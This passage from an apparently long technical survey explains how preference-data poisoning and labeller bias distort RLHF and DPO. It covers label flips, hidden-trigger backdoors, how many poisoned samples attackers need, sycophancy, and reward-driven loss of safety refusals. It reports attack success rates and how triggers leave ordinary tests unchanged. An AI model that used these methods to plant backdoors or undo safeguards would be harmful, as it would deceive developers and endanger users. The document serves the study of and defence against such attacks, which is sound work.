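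Average accuracy understates how much flipped labels change a model, even when the flips are random. In Wu's smaller model, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, yet the model ranked about 20% of the test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. Roughly 12% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so most of the change cancelled out. Statistical tests could detect flips in even 10% of the labels, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers don't normally have.

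Annotators may not notice changed labels either. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers and then explain some of their choices. For four of each worker's explanations, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The page did not show both answers side by side, as a professional annotation tool might, so annotators could miss fewer swaps in real projects. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after release until people found it by reading the data. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

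### Labellers who lean the same way

The unsafe share can pass one half without anyone flipping a label. Honest labellers can produce the same reward gap if their preferences lean towards the worse answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out exactly how strong that leaning has to be. It studies prompts in which the user holds a false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and thinks, without being sure, that it does. Some possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake.

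For such a prompt $x$, let $y_1$ be an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, each drawn at random from what the model would say before RLHF. Let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues convert this probability into log-odds for every such mixed pair and take the average:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

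They prove in Theorem 4 that the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly, the difference in best-fitting reward between any two answers equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Over mixed pairs, these differences average to the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, and the log-odds average to $B(x)$, so this gap in mean reward equals $B(x)$.

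The theorem uses agreement only to divide the answers into two groups, so it applies equally when the groups are unsafe and safe answers. The earlier flip calculations are the special case in which all mixed pairs have the same log-odds.

The average has to be over log-odds, because counting wins can give the opposite result. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Labellers then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are about 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, and their weighted average is about −0.09. The learned reward is therefore slightly lower for agreement on average, although most agreeing answers still score higher than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate below 100%. A developer who audits labels by counting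 how often the unsafe answer won could therefore get the sign of the average gap wrong.

Theorem 4 also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. The assumption that Bradley–Terry fits people's preferences is the most doubtful, and Theorem 5 relaxes it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the fitted preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and fitted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

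$$\text{average reward gap} \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the correction is about 0.22. A uniform 56% preference for agreement, with log-odds of 0.24, would be just enough to guarantee a positive gap. Without such a margin, the gap can be negative even when $B(x)$ is positive. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer case in which $B(x)$ is about 0.32 and the fitted gap is about −0.07.

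Labellers may lean towards agreement because they find a supportive answer more pleasant or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This happens when users give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and in annotation projects where workers hold their own conversations with the model. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing judgements from people who wrote the prompt with judgements from people who didn't.

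They measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The figure was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

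These reward models thus favoured correction on most prompts, but an average over all prompts would have hidden the large minority where they did not. The size of that minority is uncertain because the researchers produced the two groups of answers with different instructions, one to support the user and the other to put accuracy first. The answers may therefore also have differed in tone, confidence or length, and a reward model could have responded to those differences. The experiment shows that the gaps exist, but it does not test the theorems' account of their origin, because it started from finished reward models and did not measure the human preferences used to train them. Still, the sign of the gap predicted whether agreement became more or less common when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

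### Labellers who disagree

The probabilities in these theorems are averages over everyone who might give a label. Such an average can hide how much an answer matters to each person, because each comparison counts as one vote however much the labeler stands to lose. For example, suppose nine in ten users slightly prefer a piece of diet advice to a cautious alternative, by 1 point on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model. For the remaining user, the advice is dangerous and 20 points worse than the alternative. The nine each pick the advice about 73% of the time and the tenth almost never does, so it wins about 66% of comparisons. The fitted reward therefore rates the advice 0.65 points above the alternative, although it is 1.1 points worse for users on average.

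*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses this problem in general. It compares the average benefit that users get from the trained policy with the highest average benefit they could get from any policy equally close to the reference model. In the worst case, RLHF falls short by a factor that grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices reflect their own benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. When the policy has to stay close to the reference model, the factor can grow exponentially. The exponential result relies on a contrived case in which the people who gave feedback mostly compared answers that the reference model almost never produces. This section needs only the milder conclusion that a reward fitted to honest labels from a mixed population can rank a more harmful answer first, and that collecting more labels of the same kind will not correct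 it.

### The same bias without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to fit badly, but the same log-odds determine its solution. Let $y_u$ be the unsafe answer, $y_s$ the safe one, and $q$ again the share of labels that favour $y_u$. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible policy, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

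The left side is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. If 400 of the 500 labels on the hazardous topic favour the unsafe answer, the implied gap is 1.39, the same as for the reward model. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the unsafe answer's probability to the safe answer's becomes four times what it was in the reference model, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger. Gölz and colleagues also treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent in their analysis, so their result about mixed populations covers both. Developers can calculate implied rewards from the probabilities and look for such gaps, but DPO does not require this.

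*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by Yang, Xu and Lai, analyzes single flips in more detail for DPO with log-linear policies. Such a policy describes each answer by a fixed list of numerical features, $\psi(x,y)$, and learns only a list of weights, $\theta$. The probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^{\top}\theta)$. A language model is far more complicated, since training also changes how it represents its inputs, but the simpler case allows exact results.

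Take a pair whose winner and loser differ in their features by $d = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$, and let $m$ be the winner's current lead in implied reward. The pair pushes the weights in the direction of $d$ with strength $\beta\sigma(-m)$. If somebody flips the label, the pair pushes in the opposite direction with strength $\beta\sigma(m)$. The flip therefore removes one push and adds the other, and since $\sigma(-m) + \sigma(m) = 1$, the total change is always

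$$-\beta\sigma(-m)\,d - \beta\sigma(m)\,d = -\beta d$$

If the policy has no preference yet, the flip removes a push of $0.5\beta$ and adds an opposing one of $0.5\beta$. If the policy already favours the honest winner by 2 points, the figures are about $0.12\beta$ and $0.88\beta$. The sum is $\beta$ in both cases, so the effect of a flip on the gradient doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

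This gives a minimum number of flips. Choose a target policy that an attacker wants training to produce, and let $g$ be the gradient of the honest data's loss at that policy. It measures how strongly the honest data, together with a regularisation term that holds the weights near their starting values, would pull the policy away from the target. For training to settle there, the flips have to cancel $g$. Yang, Xu and Lai assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so $d$ is no longer than 2 and one flip contributes at most $2\beta$. The number of flips must then satisfy

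$$\text{flips} \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If the attacker accepts a small remaining gradient, its size is subtracted from $\lVert g\rVert$ first.

To check this on the hazardous topic, suppose that its 500 pairs all share the same feature difference $d$, that no other pairs affect it, and that the regularisation is negligible. At a policy with an implied gap of 1.39 in favour of harm, each honest label pulls back with strength $0.8\beta\lVert d\rVert$, for a total of $400\beta\lVert d\rVert$. Each flip cancels $\beta\lVert d\rVert$, so the attacker needs 400 flips, as before. The general bound also gives 400 if $d$ has the maximum length of 2. If its length is 1, the bound gives only 200, which is valid but too low to be much use as a safety margin.

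A larger $\beta$ increases the effect of each flip, but it also multiplies the pull of every honest pair inside $g$, so most of the advantage to poisoning can cancel. The amount of opposing data matters more than $\beta$. Because the loss is a sum over pairs, doubling the number of honest pairs on a topic roughly doubles the pull that flips on that topic must overcome.

The minimum number of flips also depends on the directions of the shifts they cause. Suppose $g$ is 20 times as long as the largest shift any one flip can cause. If the shifts all point the same way, at least 20 flips are needed. If they are all at right angles to each other, a second bound in the paper raises the minimum to 400, because the shifts don't reinforce one another. Pairs on a single topic probably have similar features, which is another reason concentrated errors do more damage than scattered ones.

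All these minimums are for reaching one particular policy. An attacker who would accept any policy that answers harmful requests could choose the easiest target. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee success, because the available pairs may not combine to cancel $g$. The proof that cancelling the gradient leads to the target also depends on the loss having a single lowest point, which the log-linear form and the regularisation ensure.

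For neural networks, Yang, Xu and Lai show that flipping a preference label still changes the gradient by an exact amount, but this amount depends on the network's current weights and so changes during training. Their formula then holds only near the target, and the lower bound no longer follows. Similarly, a flip shifts a reward model's gradient by a fixed vector if the reward is a linear function of fixed features, and by a changing vector otherwise. The policy must still be trained on the resulting reward in a separate stage. The paper's experiments also used log-linear policies on fixed pairs of answers, with no text generation. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) has since proposed versions of DPO meant to withstand a limited number of flips.

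## Deliberate poisoning of preference data and how much of it is needed

In the earlier example of a hazardous topic, an attacker had to flip 400 labels out of 100,000. That calculation assumed the attacker knew which labels to flip and that the reward model treated the topic separately from everything else. In experiments on real language models, attackers have mostly needed to corrupt a larger share of the data. The share needed depends on what the attacker can change and what they want the model to do.

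Ordinary users have the least control. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a user can only write prompts and vote on the answers. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who can swap the winner and loser labels but can't change the prompts or answers. The annotator in Rando and Tramèr's study also writes prompts and hides a trigger in them, a secret word that later unlocks harmful answers. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests the same kind of trigger on DPO. The dataset supplier in *Best-of-Venom* and the platform operator in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* have even more control.

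| Study | What the attacker changes | Share of the data | Training and model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | 5% | PPO, LLaMA 7B | Answers 36% longer, slightly more of them harmful |
| Rando and Tramèr | Labels, plus a trigger in the prompts | 5%, or 3% for one topic | PPO, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Adds whole pairs | 1% or 4.6% | Best-of-N, FLAN-T5 11B | Praise or criticism of a chosen name in 18 of 24 tests |
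| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels, with or without a trigger | 0.5% with a trigger, up to 25% without | DPO, three 7B models | Harmful answers |
| *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* | Labels on one topic | 6% to 25% | PPO, GPT-2 up to 762M | Answers further from the customer's preferences |
| Hillel and colleagues | Their own prompts and votes | 10% | KTO, Zephyr 7B | A false claim chosen 65% of the time, up from 5% |

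### Flipped labels and hidden triggers

Wang and colleagues wanted to make a model's answers longer without making them less safe. Longer answers usually cost more because most providers charge by the token, a word or a fragment of one. The researchers flipped 5% of the safety labels in a public set of about 330,000 comparisons. After PPO, the average answer had grown from 63 tokens to 86. The share of answers that a separate moderation model judged harmful rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

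Wang and colleagues had chosen those flips to preserve safety. For comparison, they flipped another 5% at random among the pairs where a flip would favour the longer answer. This lengthened answers less, to an average of 74 tokens, but the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7%, even though the flips were not meant to cause harm. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons was 69.9% with and without the random flips, so this usual check would not have revealed the problem. They left open whether a more accurate reward model produces a safer policy.

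Tying the longer answers to an ordinary question word also had side effects. Harmful answers to questions *without* that word rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. The same method raised the frequency of exclamation marks from under 2% to 76%.

A secret trigger word makes the attacker's job easier because honest annotators never use it in their prompts, so every label on prompts containing it favours the harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr tested this on the 42,500 harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues' public dataset. When they altered 212 of the comparisons (0.5%), a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 42.5%, which means it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, even when they altered 10% of the data, so a developer who didn't know the trigger word would have had no reason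 to suspect an attack.

### Why the policy is harder to corrupt than the reward model

The same data had much less effect on the trained policy. At 4% poisoning, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in about 70% of comparisons that included the trigger, but the policy trained with it still behaved safely. The backdoor appeared in the policy only at 5%, ten times the share that was enough to mislead the reward model.

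Poisoned labels train the reward model directly, but they change the policy only if three things happen during reinforcement learning. A prompt containing the trigger must come up, the policy must write a harmful answer on its own, and the reward model must score that answer far enough above the safe alternatives to overcome the KL penalty.

A low poisoning rate weakens more than one of these steps. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the reward model ranks more than 40% of triggered pairs correctly, so it rewards harm inconsistently. At 5%, the trigger appears ten times as often, and the reward model ranks the harmful response higher in 72% of triggered pairs, with greater confidence. The attack also relied on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, since fresh prompts would not contain the trigger.

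When the attack succeeded, the trigger produced harmful answers even on subjects that the altered comparisons had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not have this effect, and Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's ability to generalise. A narrower attack, limited to prompts about murder, needed only 3% of the data to be poisoned but worked poorly on other subjects.

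Two of the most prolific workers in Bai and colleagues' project could together have poisoned more than 5% of the preference data if nobody was checking their labels, although Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

*Best-of-Venom* shows the two stages more clearly because it measured each one separately. The attacker wanted a model to mention a particular subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. The researchers trained the model with three rounds of Best-of-N, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate the chosen answers. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-scoring answers.

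In ten of the twelve tests with a positive tone, at least 95% of those answers praised the chosen name, often where it was irrelevant to the question. Criticism was harder to plant. In 80–95% of cases, the poisoned reward models scored the planted answers higher than the ones people had originally preferred, while their accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change.

This attacker had an advantage over an annotator because the planted answers also went into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had learned to write them before the reward model was used. The attack succeeded every time the fine-tuned model made the wanted kind of mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. The researchers infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably fail unless a clean model already produced such answers about that often. When they instead used a clean reward model to pick from the poisoned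 model's answers, it rarely chose the planted mentions until most of the answers contained them. Keeping either the fine-tuning data or the reward model clean can therefore block much of the attack.

The operator of an RLHF platform doesn't need to limit how many labels it flips. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* describes a scenario in which a customer wants a model to produce less hate speech, and the operator secretly flips the labels on that subject. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons concerned hate speech. Flipping all of those lowered the accuracy of one reward model from 65.7% to 59.1% and another from 66.7% to 63.4%. The poisoned reward models tended to give higher scores to text from the targeted categories.

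The researchers then trained three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO and scored the results with a clean reward model. Flipping even a quarter of the hate-speech labels, about 6% of the whole dataset, visibly shifted the scores, although the pattern differed between models. The largest GPT-2 seemed to give worse answers in general. The researchers did not count hateful answers, so the experiment shows more clearly that the models departed from the customer's preferences than that they produced more hate speech. The customer would not find the flipped labels by inspecting their own copy of the data, because the flips happen after they hand it over.

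### What changes without a reward model

With DPO, labels act on the policy without this intermediate step, so one would expect poisoning to be cheaper.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this on the same 42,500 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had used, with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. They report that a trigger in 0.5% of the data is enough, compared with the 4–5% needed for PPO. The lower figure combines the effects of two changes, because the researchers switched to DPO and also chose which pairs to corrupt much more carefully.

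Their own comparison separates the two. They asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average ratings for prompts with the trigger were:

| Share poisoned | Pairs picked at random | Pairs picked for effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

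When pairs were chosen at random, poisoning 0.5% of the data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and a clear effect appeared only at about 4%, so DPO was roughly as hard to poison this way as PPO. Careful selection of pairs explains the rest of the reduction in how much data must be poisoned. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that selecting pairs had barely helped Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO, and suspect that PPO's two stages of learning offer some protection. That is plausible, but the two teams selected pairs in different ways, and Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO.

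Selecting which pairs to poison is also hard for an outsider. The researchers first trained a clean model on the whole dataset to find the most influential pairs. The best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so an attacker would need to know which model the developer was training. On Mistral, poisoning 0.5% of the data had a much weaker effect than poisoning 1%.

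Without a trigger, the attack needed far more corrupted data, because an attacker who wants the model to be harmful in general has to outweigh honest labels on the same kinds of request. Corrupting a well-chosen 25% of the data had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%, the point at which random flips leave no preference for the safe answer.

### A user who can only prompt and vote

All of these attackers had privileged access to the training data. Hillel and colleagues asked what someone could do through an ordinary chat window. Such a user can't write the model's answers, but can prompt it so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then approve that answer whenever it appears.

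In the main experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The researchers trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, with KTO, which learns from single votes. The attacker tried to make the model treat a nonexistent animal as real. The model picked the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 65% afterwards. When the attacker could write training examples directly, this rose to 97%. With only a user's access, the attacker therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible increase. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

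The attack also worked on more serious subjects. The model's preference for false financial headlines rose from 34% to 81%. When asked to write code to connect to a sensitive online service, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs.

The attack on factual claims was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. After training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% poisoned, the model went back to what it had known before. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Switching from KTO to DPO also weakened the attack, lowering its success rate to about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These figures suggest that the training method matters a good deal, although Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable.

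They suggest that the insecure code was easier to plant because the model already knew how to write it. Feedback only had to make one familiar habit more likely than another, whereas planting the imaginary animal required the model to abandon something it had learned. If that explanation is right, harmful compliance may also be easier to plant than the animal, since a model that refuses a request often still knows how to answer it. The experiments did not include requests that a safety-trained model would refuse.

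### A fixed share or a fixed number

A single user can't supply 10% of the feedback for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Whether that makes the service safe depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of comparisons. If the attacker needs 5% of the data, they must supply 50,000 bad comparisons in a dataset of a million. If a few hundred are enough for a dataset of any size, collecting more honest feedback gives no protection.

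Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false financial claim 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback does little to cancel them because it concerns other things.

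Rando and Tramèr had tentatively concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the absolute number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran PPO over it twice, the trigger appeared about 2,550 times during training, compared with 2,130 times in one pass at 5%, yet the attack was weaker. This evidence is thin because repeating prompts is not equivalent to adding new ones, and they never changed the size of the dataset.

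Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later provided the strongest evidence for a fixed number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across these sizes. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. In pretraining, however, a model learns by imitating text, so malicious documents affect it directly, without the reward model used in RLHF.

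Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds preference pairs to an existing dataset to produce a particular policy. For both RLHF and DPO, they prove an upper bound on how many added pairs the attacker needs. The bound grows with the amount of clean data, but this doesn't prove that the attacker must add more pairs as the dataset grows.

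Their lower bound, which they prove for DPO, actually falls as the clean data grow. A short calculation shows why. They use the same log-linear policies as Yang, Xu and Lai, and their version of the DPO loss includes an extra penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving the weights $\theta$ away from their starting point $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When training settles, the push from the data balances this penalty. Measured along the line from the starting weights to the final ones, the balance is

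$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}} = \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The sum covers all pairs, clean and injected, and $m_i$ is how much higher the final policy's implied reward is for the recorded winner of pair $i$ than for the loser. Each pair contributes at most about 0.28, which happens when $m_i$ is about 1.28. If the right-hand side is 100, training needs at least 360 pairs for the sum to reach it.

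Some of the clean pairs may happen to push towards the attacker's target. The lower bound allows for the possibility that all of them do:

$$\text{injected pairs} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda D^2}{0.28} - n$$

Here $n$ is the number of clean pairs and $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the nearest ones that would satisfy the attacker. With $\lambda D^2 = 100$ and no clean data, the attacker needs at least about 360 pairs. With 200 clean pairs, that minimum drops to about 160, and with 360 or more, the bound no longer guarantees any minimum.

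Clean pairs can also counteract the poisoning. If the target policy ranks a clean pair in the wrong order by 2 points, then $m_i = -2$ and the pair contributes about −1.76 to the sum. Offsetting it takes more than six injected pairs. If every clean pair had this effect, the number of injected pairs would have to grow in proportion to the dataset.

Suppose that the poisoned pairs involve only features that no clean pair shares, as a hidden trigger might allow, and that the attacker doesn't care what the model does on other inputs. The loss then splits into two independent parts, and changing the model's behaviour on the poisoned features by a given amount takes the same number of poisoned pairs whether there are ten thousand clean ones or ten million. Within this simplified model, both sides of the dispute can be right. A fixed number of poisoned pairs is enough to change a narrow behaviour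 that the clean data doesn't cover, but an attacker who wants to reverse the model's behaviour on common requests needs more of them as the number of honest labels grows.

The experiments fit this picture reasonably well, although language models are not log-linear and clean data are never wholly unrelated to a trigger. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' work and the false headlines in Hillel and colleagues' were narrow goals that little of the clean data counteracted. The attack that needed 25% of the data was the one without a trigger, so honest labels counteracted it everywhere.

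On-policy training may be an exception. Developers often draw a limited number of prompts for reinforcement learning from a much larger collection. If the collection grows while the numbers of poisoned prompts and rollouts stay the same, fewer rollouts contain the trigger, and the poisoned share matters again. None of the experiments described here enlarged the dataset while holding the number of poisoned pairs constant and then ran the full process with PPO.

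Label flips are somewhat different because each one removes an honest label as well as adding a bad one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) showed that earlier attacks had used more flips than necessary. When a dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, different sets of labels can produce the same rewards, and some of those sets need fewer flips.

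They applied this method to Wang and colleagues' attack, which flips 5% of the labels, and trained three models with DPO. It reduced the number of flips needed by 8–13% on a dataset of 74,000 pairs and by 20–30% on one of 161,000. It made no difference on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had fewer pairs than features. An attacker needed to flip a smaller share of the labels in larger datasets, but the number of flips still rose from about 3,300 on the middle dataset to about 6,000 on the largest. Part of the reduction on the largest dataset also weakened the attack. For example, one model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

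Nika and colleagues also compared the two training methods and concluded that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. This appears to contradict the experiments on DPO. But the comparison depends on the lower bound above, so it is informative only when clean data are scarce or the target is very distant. It also depends on the extra penalty, which the standard DPO loss doesn't have. For a large dataset and a narrow trigger, the experiments are a better guide.

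### From experiments to deployed models

The largest model in these preference-poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters, and most had 7 billion or fewer. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range from which to predict how a current commercial model would behave. Hillel and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, would produce the false answers they wanted to reward, and it did about 43% of the time. They could not train it on their votes or test the safeguards a provider might apply to user feedback.

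Most of the attackers also knew far more than a real one would. Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker could access the entire preference dataset, which they called a worst case, and Kusaka and colleagues assumed the same. The attacker in Nika and colleagues' proofs also knows how the developer will train the model and can construct any preference pair they need. An annotator who sees only their own tasks couldn't choose which preference labels to flip as efficiently. The user in Hillel and colleagues' attack needs no such access, but the researchers assembled that user's feedback themselves, and no one tried to detect it.

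Many of the models also had little or no prior safety training. Rando and Tramèr, for instance, started from the pretrained version of Llama 2, so their attack mainly kept the model from learning to refuse when the trigger was present, and did not have to undo refusals learned in earlier training.

None of these studies documents such an attack on a deployed model. That is only weak evidence that attacks haven't happened, because a well-made trigger leaves ordinary test scores unchanged and a company that found one might not announce it.

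## How a safety-trained model comes to produce the harmful answers that are rewarded

Many of the models in the poisoning experiments had little safety training to undo, but researchers have also made safety-trained models comply with most harmful requests by rewarding harmful answers. PPO and GRPO learn only from the policy's own rollouts, so if a policy refused every harmful request every time, there would be no harmful answers to reinforce, however large the reward. Safety training makes such answers unlikely but still possible, and a training run samples far more answers than a typical safety test does.

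### One harmful answer among refusals

In the earlier GRPO example, the group contained one robbery plan with a reward of 1 and three refusals with a reward of 0. The plan had an advantage of about 1.73, and each refusal had an advantage of about −0.58. A group of four refusals gave no training signal.

A lone harmful answer in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, so training reinforces it more strongly in a larger group. Its advantage is about 1.73 in a group of 4 and 3.87 in a group of 16. If the refusals all earn 0, cutting the harmful answer's reward from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change its advantage, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink in the same proportion. A reward that only slightly favours an unsafe answer can therefore move the policy as much as one that strongly favours it. The effect is weaker when the refusals also differ in score, as they usually do with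 a reward model, because those differences add to the standard deviation.

The same arithmetic can hinder safety training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that as a model's answers to a harmful prompt become more alike, GRPO has fewer contrasts between safe and unsafe answers to learn from. On difficult prompts the training signal can vanish, so the policy gets no clear direction towards safer behaviour.

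### Rare answers in a long training run

Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A safety test that samples one answer to each of 400 harmful requests has about a 4% chance of catching one, so it would probably report perfect refusal. In a training run with 12,800 rollouts on such requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{12800} \approx 0.72$$

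One rewarded answer may not change the policy much, however. Take a simplified policy that has only two possible answers, a plan with probability $p$ and a refusal with probability $1-p$, and let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between them. If $z$ is the log-odds of the plan, the slope of the average reward with respect to $z$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

This is how strongly on-policy training pushes the model towards the plan, averaged over many rollouts. The push is $0.09\Delta$ at $p = 0.1$ and 900 times weaker at $p = 0.0001$. It grows as the plan becomes more common, until the two answers are equally likely. Until then, each successful update makes the next one more likely and larger.

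If every update moves the log-odds in proportion to this slope, a plan that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 750 times as many updates to reach even odds as one that starts at 1 in 10. About 90% of those updates come before its probability reaches 1 in 1,000. GRPO makes the updates larger by dividing by the standard deviation, but a group with no harmful answer still contributes nothing.

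*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that when a prompt's rewards have a small standard deviation, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, whether the average reward is high or low. The result also holds for PPO. Optimisers that rescale the whole update don't solve the problem, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the update.

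Safety-trained models usually refuse fewer than 9,999 in 10,000 harmful requests. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Before any harmful training, the models gave unsafe answers to between 7.75% and 21.5% of the requests. At the lower rate, about 28% of groups of four answers would contain at least one unsafe answer, and at the higher rate about 62% would.

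Those figures assume that every request has the same failure rate. But a model may often give harmful answers to some requests and almost never to others, and the second kind would provide no training signal of their own. The same weights handle all requests, though, so what a model learns from its harmful answers to some can carry over to the rest. Feng and colleagues trained models on one collection of harmful requests and found that they also became much more compliant on other collections.

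### Small steps towards compliance

A model can move from refusing a harmful request to giving a complete plan in several steps. Its answers might include a flat refusal, a refusal followed by general remarks, a vague outline, and a detailed plan with a warning attached. If the reward has only two levels, every answer short of the full plan gets no reward. A graded reward scores each slightly less safe answer a little higher than the one before, so training can reinforce these intermediate answers long before the model writes a full plan.

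In the simplified policy, suppose four steps separate a refusal from the full plan, and each step appears in a tenth of the answers once the previous one has become common. The probability of jumping directly from refusal to plan is then about $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. If each step earns a quarter of the full reward, raising all four in turn from 10% to 90% of answers takes about 425 units of training, compared with about 10,030 for the direct jump. Learning step by step is roughly 24 times as fast, even though each step has a smaller reward gap. The speedup could be greater with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation largely removes the slowdown caused by small gaps.

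Real answers don't fall into such neat steps, and nobody has measured the steps this way. But graded rewards are common. A reward model fitted to preference pairs scores every answer on a continuous scale, so if it has learned to reward harmful answers on some topic, it will probably score a partly compliant answer above a refusal.

### Experiments that reward harm directly

Feng and colleagues trained their three models with GRPO on harmful requests without answers, using a graded harmfulness score as the reward. For comparison, they trained each model by supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers written by others, with a similar amount of computing and at several levels of intensity. A separate classifier judged the results. For supervised fine-tuning, the table shows the version that gave the most unsafe answers on HarmBench. It also shows scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

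| | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B: unsafe answers | 13.8% | 39.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B: mathematics | 81.0% | 40.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe answers | 7.8% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics | 89.4% | 49.4% | 89.2% |
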